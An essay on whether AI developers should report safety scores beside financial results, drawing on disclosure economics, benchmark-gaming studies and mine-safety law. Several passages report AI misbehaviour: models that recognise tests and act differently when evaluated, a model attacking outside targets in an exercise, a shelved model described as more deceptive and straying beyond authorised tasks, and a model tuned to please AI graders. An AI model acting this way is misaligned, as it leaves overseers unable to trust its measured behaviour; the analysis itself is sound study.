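Revenue effort falls by as much as *u* does, so the published score now needs a *v* of only one third, instead of one half, for true safety to improve. This supports publishing safety scores where the pressure for revenue is strong. At a revenue reward of 1.2, the developer does no safety work of either kind, so rewarding even a poor score is better than rewarding none. A company that does a lot of careful work nobody measures has the most to lose from a badly chosen score.

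Employers can also protect unmeasured work by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. A listed company can't easily make its shareholders care less about revenue, but it can restrict what its staff do to earn it. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure. An equivalent rule at an AI developer would bar the sale of any model until reviewers with no stake in the sale have approved it.

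### Why silence should count as bad news

The multitask model takes the published score as given, but companies mostly choose which scores to publish. Two economists argued in 1981 that this choice hardly matters, because readers will assume the worst about anything a company leaves out.

Economists use the term "unraveling" for a process in which some developers' disclosures give others a reason to disclose. Suppose five developers have tested their models and found failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If nobody publishes, investors assume the average, 3%, for each. The developers with 1% and 2% benefit from publishing because their rates are below that average. The average for the other three is then 4%, so the developer with 3% publishes too. The average for the last two is then 4.5%, so the developer with 4% also publishes. Investors can now work out that the one that hasn't published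 has a rate of 5%.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models disclosure using a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not lie. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to this skepticism is to reveal everything. Vagueness doesn't help him either, because a skeptical buyer who hears that a failure rate is "below 5%" will assume that it is only just below. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* independently reaches the same result.

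If this argument held for AI companies, they would report bias without being required to. Yet about two thirds of the scores in Reuel and colleagues' survey of model releases were zeros, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong. *Disclosure models*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University (Jiang, 2025), names two of them, that publishing costs nothing and that readers know the company has the information. The argument also assumes that readers notice what is missing and care about it.

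To compare these assumptions, suppose a company's shares are worth between 0 and 100 depending on its test result, with every value equally likely. The table shows how many of the companies that ran the test would hide the result if one assumption failed.

| Assumption that fails | Tested companies that stay silent | Value of a silent company's shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the very worst | 0 |
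| Publishing is free (it costs 10) | Worst 20% | 10 |
| All investors notice a missing score (half don't) | Worst 33% | 33 |
| Every company ran the test (half didn't) | Worst 41% | 41 |

The row on costs follows a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. If publishing a result costs 10, a company worth 20 is left with 10, which is also the average value of the companies below it, so it gains nothing by publishing. A company worth 19 also stays silent, even though its result is better than those of most other silent companies. Putting a number on a web page costs almost nothing, but doing so can be expensive if it helps competitors or invites a lawsuit. Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* (2001) surveys the research on what managers choose to disclose.

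Investors who overlook a missing score value the silent company at the average, 50. If they make up half the market, and the price is midway between the valuations of attentive and inattentive investors, companies worth up to 33 can gain by withholding their scores. A reader of a system card with no heading for bias may easily overlook the omission. Publishing the scores with financial results might help, because analysts compare annual reports line by line and would notice if a figure disappeared.

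In this example, a company can best hide a bad score when investors don't know whether it ran the test. Investors can't distinguish a developer that hid a bad score from one that never had a score, so they value the shares of both at 41. If they could tell the two apart, shares in the company that didn't run the test would be worth 50 on average. A rule requiring companies to list the tests they ran, but not the results, could fix this. Investors would then know which silent companies were hiding a score, and unraveling could start again.

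A rule that makes companies list every test they run might also discourage testing. In the example, a company gains from testing in secret because it can publish a good result and bury a bad one. It would avoid the test only if the test were expensive or a buried result might come out later, for instance in a lawsuit. If companies had to list every test, they could no longer quietly bury a bad result, and some might not test at all. A rule that names the tests a company must run is therefore safer than one that only makes it list the tests it chose to run.

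Companies may also stay silent because they don't know what their readers want. Bond et al. show that a cautious company can prefer silence when its audience's preferences are uncertain, since silence makes its results depend less on those preferences. Political even-handedness is a likely example. Some customers would welcome a chatbot that treats both parties identically and others would complain of false balance, so even an excellent score could lose business. Investors who took such a company's silence as a sign of a bad score would be wrong. Bond et al. also find that companies disclose less if the rules make them tell everyone at once. A developer that now shares bias test results privately with a few large customers might stop if it had to give them to the whole stock market.

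### A model of safety reports for investors

Economists have also modeled what happens when a company publishes a report on its social performance beside its accounts. Friedman, Heinle and Luneva (2022) sent the SEC one such model of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports in *Public Input on The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors*. Their follow-up paper, *Implications of investor-focused ESG reporting ... and misreporting*, compares a company that publishes only accounts with one that also publishes an ESG report. They note that the analysis also applies to other side effects that some investors care about, so bias or rule-breaking can replace carbon emissions in the model.

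In the follow-up, a manager who wants a high share price chooses how much effort to put into safety. All investors care about cash flow and a fraction of them also care about safety. They can't observe the effort, so they infer it from the two reports, and the manager can exaggerate either report at a cost. What happens when the company adds a safety report depends on how safety affects cash flow:

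| Effect of safety effort on cash flow | Actual safety | Cash flow | Exaggeration in the accounts | Temptation in the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | Rises | Rises | Falls | To overstate safety |
| Lowers it moderately | Rises | Falls | Rises | To overstate safety |
| Lowers it a lot | Falls | Rises | Falls | To understate safety |

Efficiency probably belongs in the first row, because it saves money. Resistance to prompt injection may belong there too, since business customers want it. In these cases all investors welcome a good score, and the manager has a stronger reason to earn one.

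In the last row, investors take a good safety score as a sign that the company is giving up money. The share price falls when the score rises, so the manager does less for safety and may play down what the company still does. Friedman and colleagues call this understatement "brownwashing" and cite a study in which many US energy utilities understated their cuts in carbon emissions. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits for the Pentagon could belong in this row if the lost business is large and few shareholders share the company's view.

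The border between the second and third rows lies where the cash flow lost per unit of safety effort equals

λη(1 + σₓ² ÷ σ_f²).

Here λ is the fraction of investors who care about safety, η is the safety that a unit of effort produces, σₓ² is the variation in cash flow from everything else the company does, and σ_f² is the noise in the accounts. Suppose a fifth of investors care, a unit of effort produces safety that they value at $1 a share, and the two variances are equal. The threshold is then 0.2 × 1 × 2, or 40 cents. Reporting safety encourages it if it costs less than that and discourages it if it costs more.

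Cutting the noise in the accounts to a quarter of its original level moves the border to $1. With precise accounts, investors can see what the company earned, so they can use a good safety score to learn about safety and don't need to treat it as a hint that profits will suffer. This may be the best theoretical argument for publishing safety and financial figures together. But the accounts in the model measure all the cash that shareholders will ever receive, whereas an AI developer's quarterly results reveal little about its profits in ten years, so the real border may be closer than an audited revenue figure suggests.

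The company's interest is a poor guide to whether a safety report improves safety. In the example, when safety costs between 20 and 40 cents, the report increases safety but can lower the share price, so a manager who wants a high price may refuse to publish it. Above 40 cents, the report raises the share price because the company cuts back on safety, and the manager might publish it voluntarily. A legal requirement to publish would do the most good when safety costs between 20 and 40 cents, and would do harm above 40 cents.

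### When the model predicts greenwashing

In this model, greenwashing means overstating social performance, and it occurs whenever the share price rises with the reported score. The expected exaggeration equals the price response (how strongly the share price responds to the reported score) divided by the cost of misreporting. If the price response is 0.3 and the cost is 1, the manager inflates the score by 0.3. If regulators triple the cost with heavier penalties, the inflation falls to 0.1. The manager's real effort stays the same, because it depends on the price response and the cost of effort.

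Investors expect managers to exaggerate their scores, so they subtract the average exaggeration and are not misled on average. Managers still have to exaggerate, because investors would mark down an honest score by the same amount. Investors can't correct each score exactly, since they don't know how willing each manager is to exaggerate. For AI scores, even the average exaggeration would be hard to guess, because investors know little about how much training on test-like questions can raise a bias score.

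If more investors start to care about safety, companies put more real effort into it and also exaggerate more. Exaggeration can therefore rise across an industry while actual safety improves, so catching more companies exaggerating wouldn't prove that reporting had failed.

In their letter, Friedman and colleagues also discuss "real greenwashing", in which a manager shifts effort toward whatever the report covers. Their example is a company that cuts carbon emissions, which it reports, and pays less attention to releases of hazardous chemicals, which it doesn't. But in their equations, more effort on one goal doesn't make effort on another harder, so effort on a goal missing from the report doesn't change. It would fall only if the two goals competed for the manager's effort, as they do in the multitask model.

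The letter also compares reports that weight each activity by its effect on cash flow with reports that weight it by its effect on society. When perfectly accurate accounts are already available, both kinds of report lead to the same cash flow, but the second leads to social performance at least as good. This is because the accounts give managers enough reason to pursue profit, so the other report can concentrate on what the accounts leave out. If investors care mainly about money, a safety report built on the materiality test would be closer to the first kind and would mostly duplicate an incentive the accounts already provide.

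### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law is a sound warning to people who read scores, but it is an incomplete reason not to publish them, because a measure can become less accurate while the thing it measures improves. In the worked example with *v* = 0.8, the effort behind the score rises by 133% and true safety by only 22%. The score badly exaggerates the progress, but users are still safer. With *v* = 0.3, the score rises by just as much and users are worse off. The law applies equally to both cases, so the decision to publish has to depend on *v* and on how strongly the measured and unmeasured work compete.

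A score can also mislead when nobody has made it a target. If only developers with good results publish, the average published score will be better than the industry average, even if every figure is accurate. Replacing an overused test with a new one can reduce gaming, but it doesn't correct for selective publication.

### Predictions to check

All these models simplify. They have one company making one set of choices, and they assume that everyone knows how effort turns into scores. But they lead to predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

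- **New tests lag behind published ones.** The gap should be widest where the published test captures little of what matters. Where it captures most of it, results on new tests should rise too. AI benchmarks offer the most direct evidence.
- **Neglected goals suffer where work competes.** Unreported performance should decline after reporting starts mainly where the same people or budget serve both goals. If it improves instead, the two kinds of work probably help each other.
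- **Cost determines the direction.** Reporting should improve conduct most reliably where good conduct saves money or costs little. Where it is very expensive and few investors care about it, reporting to investors could make it worse.
- **Investors' attention increases both effort and exaggeration.** Both should grow when share prices respond more strongly to a figure. Higher penalties for misreporting should reduce the exaggeration without reducing the effort.
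- **Volunteers look better than conscripts.** When a law forces silent companies to publish, their results should on average be worse than those of companies that had already published. If they are about the same, the silence had more to do with cost, uncertain audiences or indifference than with bad results.

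## Studies of AI scores that became targets

Developers competed over AI scores long before anyone proposed reporting them beside revenue, so researchers can already check whether published scores rise faster than the behavior they are meant to measure improves. Much of the evidence comes from general model tests, not safety tests, but the same problems can affect both.

### Safety scores that track capability

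If a safety test mostly measures how capable a model is, scores on it can rise without anyone working on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this was among the models of the time. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' test results.

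They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
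|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
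| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, puts the share of tests with a high correlation at around half.

Results on BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions differed greatly. The disambiguated questions mostly test reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for presenting results on these questions as a safety measure, even though BBQ's creators included them only as a check on the ambiguous ones.

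An improvement on a safety test can be real even when scores on the test correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, even if its developer only made it bigger. But the developer can't fairly present that gain as the result of safety work. For example, if earlier models gained two points on a safety test for every point of capability, a new model that gains five points of capability and ten on the safety test has improved only as much as the trend predicts.

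The researchers point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good either, since a test that produced random numbers would correlate with nothing. The estimates are also rough, because with 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to over 60%. The models ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over a hundred billion, and across such a range, almost any skill improves with size. The leading models of 2026 are closer in size, so the correlations among them may be weaker.

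Ren and colleagues recommended that the creators of safety tests publish each test's correlation with capability, and that developers avoid tests where it is high. Some safety scores are also now so close together that they hardly distinguish one developer from another. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, a set of tests that includes BBQ. Harder conditions still reveal weaknesses. On another test, AILuminate, nearly every model's score fell when testers used jailbreaks, in some cases by a full grade or more.

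### Publishing the best of many scores

Users of the website Chatbot Arena ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, with more credit for beating strong opponents. These scores measure users' preferences rather than safety, but a company can choose which results to publish for either kind of test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests. It found that some companies were privately testing many variants of a model without having to publish every score. It counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the first three months of 2025, when Meta was about to release Llama 4.

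The best of many noisy scores is too high on average, even if each score is measured fairly. Suppose that every variant's true score is 1,200, but that chance moves the measured score up or down by 20 points with equal probability. A company that tests one variant gets 1,200 on average. If it tests two and reports the better score, it gets 1,220 unless both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 1,210. With five variants the average is about 1,219, a gain of 19 points even though no variant is any better.

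The researchers tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The size of Meta's gain is unknown because its variants presumably differed and the researchers could not see the variants' private scores.

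LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, because 3,000 votes leave a typical error of about six points, and the best of 50 such scores would be roughly 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to argue for a much larger effect, but their paper gives the result as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena fairly objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, since the gain depends directly on that spread.

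LMArena also points out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. This doesn't rebut the argument, because a company exploits this chance variation when it picks the higher score.

The operators' better defense is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release and reduce any initial error. If a score starts 20 points too high, it will be about 10 points too high once the model has received as many new votes as it had before, and two points too high after nine times as many. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

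A figure in a system card or an annual report isn't updated with new votes. A company could still remove the error that comes from choosing a variant by its score if it tested the chosen variant again on a fresh set of prompts and published only the second result.

LMArena argues that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. Selection can produce real gains. When the researchers submitted two different variants of a larger Aya model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. Readers therefore can't tell from a high published score whether a company set out to exploit noise or just wanted to release its best candidate.

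The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public replies didn't address cherry-picking. He argued that a company able to test dozens of models and quietly drop the low scores has a strong incentive to game the site, and that the missing scores would have helped people judge how well the company builds models. LMArena's estimate of 11 points addresses part of his complaint, but the dropped scores are still missing. Several of the paper's authors also have an interest in the dispute because they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

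A developer could similarly vary test settings such as the prompt format, running a bias test with ten formats and publishing the best result. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results in their collection lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

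### Training on the test

Companies whose models appear often on Chatbot Arena see more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To measure how much this data helps, they trained versions of a model with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit was limited on other tasks, which is the usual sign of gaming.

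LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI grader, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings and those from human voters are 98.6% correlated. Their experiment shows that this kind of training would raise scores, but not that any company has done it on purpose.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws found in the previous three months. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39% on that version. Some of the drop could be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. OpenAI's decision to run the new test and publish the lower score suggests that it cared about more than high scores.

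Keeping most of the questions private can protect a test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it published 600 questions, a tenth of the total. If developers had trained their models on those, the models would do better on the public questions than on the private ones. But in October 2026, 86 models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. A few models could still have gained from training on the public questions without changing the average much, but this is good evidence that a well-known test can stay reliable.

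### Accuracy and guessing

AA-Omniscience also shows how the choice of score can encourage bad behavior. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer costs no more than admitting ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess right on a tenth of the rest:

| | Admits ignorance | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 64 |
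| Wrong | 0 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 64% |
| Correct minus wrong | 60 | 28 |

A developer who reported only accuracy would present the second model as the better one, even though it gives its users 36 false answers.

Artificial Analysis therefore publishes two other figures. The first is a net score that adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. Guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital might prefer to subtract three points for a wrong answer, which would raise that threshold to 75%. The second figure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

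The leading models differ widely on this rate. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also ranks it second for accuracy. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. An annual report that gave only accuracy would not show this difference.

A low hallucination rate alone can also be misleading. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be roughly 57%, nearly the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Its lead on the net score therefore comes from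 its high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was higher for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. Between those two tests, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but this should have had little effect on the rate, which ignores correct answers.

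Net scores have risen quickly since the test began. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions. Developers may have responded to a score that penalizes wrong answers, but models also learned many more facts that year, which raises the net score too.

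### Improving one score at the expense of another

In the multitask model, goals compete because staff have limited time. Goals can also compete inside the AI model itself, so even a company with unlimited staff would have to choose between them. Stanford HAI describes three studies of such conflicts.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs and tried to improve one property at a time. To protect privacy, they added random noise during training, which makes it harder to tell whose data the model was trained on. Privacy improved on all four sets, but fairness got worse and accuracy fell by as much as 33 percentage points. Training for fairness worked only on the set with the most unequal mix of people, and it made the classifiers less robust to changes in the images.

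Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging patients' data. In a test with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection cut accuracy by 14.8 points. Hospitals with less data were affected more, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. Encrypting the data kept the results fairer than adding noise, but it took two to three times as much computing power. With either method, a company that published figures for privacy, fairness and efficiency would look worse on at least one of them.

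The third study, by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), compared 11 existing language models. GPT-4 scored highest for accuracy and robustness, while Llama 2 7B scored highest for avoiding toxic output, with 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. No model was best at everything, but the developers may have had different priorities, so the comparison doesn't show that training for one goal made a model worse at another.

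Evidence is mixed on Stanford HAI's conclusion that improving one property tends to worsen another. When Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on more varied images to make them robust, accuracy and explainability also improved, and privacy and fairness declined only slightly. Large chatbots may also behave differently from image classifiers. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Mythos 5 on political even-handedness while refusing fewer requests. When companies try to improve one score, the sensible precaution is to publish it with the scores most likely to fall as a result.

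### Models that recognize tests

Some models can detect that a task is, or may be, a test. If they behave differently as a result, their scores don't reflect their behavior in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of tasks when it doesn't detect a test and in 1% when it does. If it detects 60% of tests, its measured rate is 2.6%. A successor with the same two rates that detects 90% of tests would score 1.4%. Its developer could report that rule-breaking had nearly halved, although users would see no improvement.

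A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Either error could have distorted the 12% rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in the AI Security Institute's exercise.

This problem is harder to fix than the others. Fresh questions correct for selection and memorization, but they can still be recognizable as a test. Tasks taken from real work should be harder to recognize as tests, which is another advantage of OpenAI's replays of its staff's past programming tasks.

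### A score that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal safety test results, though it had planned to release the model in October. Reuters quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

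This decision is better evidence about motives than any of the studies of scores because OpenAI gave something up, though how much is less clear. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. Customers also don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its authority, so the decision may have served both safety and profit. It would be stronger evidence of OpenAI's priorities if customers would hardly have noticed the fault, as with a slight bias against one group.

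The tests had this effect without appearing in any financial report. OpenAI could act on a bad result before it became public or could affect a share price. If investors had been waiting for the score, OpenAI might have felt more pressure to fix the model, but also to find a test the model would pass.

A test that can block a release is a target. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He still considers the model "pretty misaligned". This is one blogger's judgment, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, automated graders are a poor way to decide whether such a model is ready, and OpenAI would need people to check a sample of the results.

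## Effects of mandatory disclosure in other industries

Since 2010, a US law has required listed mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law offers a rare chance to study the effect of reporting them beside financial results separately from the effect of making them public.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) examines the 151 mine-owning companies that had to comply. It is the closest study to the question of what would happen if AI companies had to report safety scores to investors.

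### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires mining companies to list serious violations, proposed penalties, deaths and legal cases in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger and orders miners out of part of a mine, the company must also file a Form 8-K within four business days.

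The inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a government agency that has posted its findings online since 2000. It usually posts them within 24 hours, which is faster than the financial reports. But few people visited the website, which ranked 54,506th among US sites in 2015, and those who did would have found it hard to tell which listed company owned a mine.

Few investors would have traced safety violations at the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway on their own. The utility PacifiCorp, which is part of Berkshire's energy group, holds two thirds of the company that owns the mine. In its annual report for 2014, Berkshire listed 47 serious violations at Bridger's underground operation, $219,000 in proposed penalties and one imminent danger order. These were far too small to matter to Berkshire's value, but the mine-safety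 law has no materiality threshold, so Berkshire had to report them.

The law applies only to mine owners registered with the SEC, so Christensen and colleagues could use other owners' mines for comparison, a method economists call difference-in-differences. For example, if citations for violations fell by 20% at registered owners' mines after 2010 and by 10% at the others, better equipment or stricter inspections might explain the 10% fall, since they would affect all mines. The researchers would attribute to the law only the further drop at registered owners' mines, from 90% to 80% of the original level, which is a fall of about 11%.

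One study compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. It measured each mine against its own past, so permanent differences between mines, such as the greater danger of coal mining, could not distort the result. At the mines whose owners had to report, citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines.

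The injury figure covers deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week. Mines owned by listed companies had about 1.45 of these a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a 13% fall means roughly one fewer a year for every 500 workers. The estimates are not very precise, with standard errors compatible with a true reduction of 5% to 16% for citations and 2% to 21% for injuries.

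### Did the mines become safer or only look safer?

Companies had to disclose deaths to investors but not other injuries, so the injury rate is a measure of safety that they had not prepared for. If companies had only learned to satisfy inspectors, citations would have fallen and injuries would have stayed about the same. Injuries fell by at least as much as citations, which is good evidence against gaming.

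Serious citations, which have to appear in the financial reports, fell by about 21%, while minor ones, which don't, fell by about 6%. Both kinds fell, so the drop can't be explained by companies persuading inspectors to downgrade serious citations to minor ones, which would have made minor citations more common. Christensen and colleagues accept that the larger fall in serious citations could reflect some change in how inspectors behaved.

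Minor citations also fell, which is further evidence against crowding out, because a company that cared only about its reported figures could have neglected minor violations. In terms of the multitask model, preventing serious violations seems to have helped with preventing minor ones, or at least not to have taken much effort away from it.

Mines report their own injuries, so the researchers left out minor ones, which are easier to hide. Failing to report an injury is punishable by up to five years in prison. The researchers found no increase in listed companies selling their most dangerous mines to private owners, which would have improved the companies' records without protecting any miners. Listed companies did become slightly more likely than other owners to close their most dangerous mines, which would make mining safer even if the remaining mines operated as before.

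### Rival explanations

The law followed a disaster, and public anger might have pushed well-known listed companies to improve even without the law. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when the Sago mine disaster also led to a new law. News coverage and Google searches about mine safety jumped then too, but the 2006 law applied to all mines. If public anger affected listed companies more, their mines should have improved more than other mines after 2006, but they did not.

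This check is clever, but it relies on one earlier disaster. The 2010 law also came soon after the financial crisis, when private companies may have struggled to pay for safety. But the researchers found that the timing of the crisis did not fit their results, and that most of the effect came from improvement at the listed owners' mines rather than neglect at the others.

Mines owned by listed companies were also much larger, averaging about 77,000 hours of work a year compared with 21,000 at the comparison mines. When the researchers weighted the comparison mines to match them in size and type, the estimated reductions shrank to about 8% for citations and 11% for injuries. An unmeasured difference between the two groups could still explain part of these reductions, but it would have to be large to explain all of them.

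### The cost in productivity

Safer mines produced less coal per hour. In the body of their working paper, Christensen and colleagues report that labor productivity fell by 7.1%. The abstract says it fell by about 0.9%, but in the body that figure is an estimate of what the fall cost the owners. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from the university where most of them worked, repeats the abstract's figure.

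The researchers assumed that a miner earns $25 an hour and digs four tons of coal in that time, which sell for $50 a ton. Wages are then $25 of every $200 in revenue, or 12.5%. If productivity falls by 7.1%, the extra labor costs about 7.1% of that 12.5%, or 0.9% of revenue. The abstract therefore describes this cost as a fall in productivity. The abstract of the journal version, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, mentions lower productivity but gives no percentage.

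The 7.1% decline is the right figure for what happened in the mines, though it covers only coal mines and is less certain than the safety results. When similar mines are compared, the estimated decline is about 6%, and the evidence for any decline is weak.

Other research on coal mines has found a similar tradeoff between safety and productivity. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that after inspectors cited a mine for a "flagrant" violation, which can bring a penalty of up to $220,000, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a disaster, mines in the same state had accident rates 18% to 80% lower and productivity 11% lower, at a cost of 2.51 times the value of the added safety.

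On these estimates, the extra safety cost more than it was worth, but that conclusion depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life or an injury. Christensen and colleagues don't say whether the disclosure law was worth its cost. Safety improvements at an AI company might delay releases or lead its models to refuse more requests, and investors who saw only a safety score would miss those effects.

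### How investors reacted

Christensen and colleagues think pressure from investors may explain why the mines became safer. In the two trading days starting when a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger order, its share price fell an average of 0.41% relative to the market. That is $41 million for a company worth $10 billion, far more than the largest penalty for a flagrant violation. But the average comes from only 187 filings, and chance alone would produce an average this far from zero about one time in twelve.

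Before the law, when imminent danger orders appeared only on MSHA's website, share prices hardly moved over the next five trading days. Once companies also had to file an 8-K, prices fell by an average of 0.70%. Among companies that filed more than once, the average fall was about 2.0% after the first filing and 0.6% after later ones. This is what you would expect if the first filing alerted investors to a problem they hadn't known about.

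Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more when a danger order appeared in an 8-K as well as on the website. Funds that describe themselves as socially responsible cut their holdings by about 16% more than other funds. But those funds held only about 0.3% of the average company's shares, so they can't have had much effect on the share price by themselves.

*Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen, 2020) found no market reaction to coal companies' regular safety disclosures, or to most accidents that killed one person. This doesn't contradict the results for 8-Ks, because quarterly reports mostly contain violations that are weeks or months old. But the finding weakens the argument that share prices made mines safer, since 114 of the 151 companies never filed an 8-K about a danger order.

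Managers may have improved safety to avoid having to make a filing, and if so, the law could work with few filings. Christensen and colleagues also suggest simpler explanations. Top executives have to certify the financial reports, so they see the mines' violations every quarter. They may also be ashamed to have the violations appear under their company's name. If these are the main reasons, safety figures in an annual report could change a company's behavior even if no investor read them.

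### What listing does to safety

A company that goes public must disclose more but also faces new pressure for profits. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed US coal mines as they passed between private and listed owners. When a listed company bought a mine, or a mine's owner went public, violations with a low probability of causing an accident rose by nearly 57%. Deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average, and coal output per hour rose by 13.2%.

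Gilje and Wittry estimate that the extra output would be worth nearly $3.19 million a year to the average mine. Violations increased mainly at the mines where productivity rose most, and only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that shareholders find it hard to tell bad luck from bad management in such years, so managers neglect risks that probably won't materialize while they are in charge.

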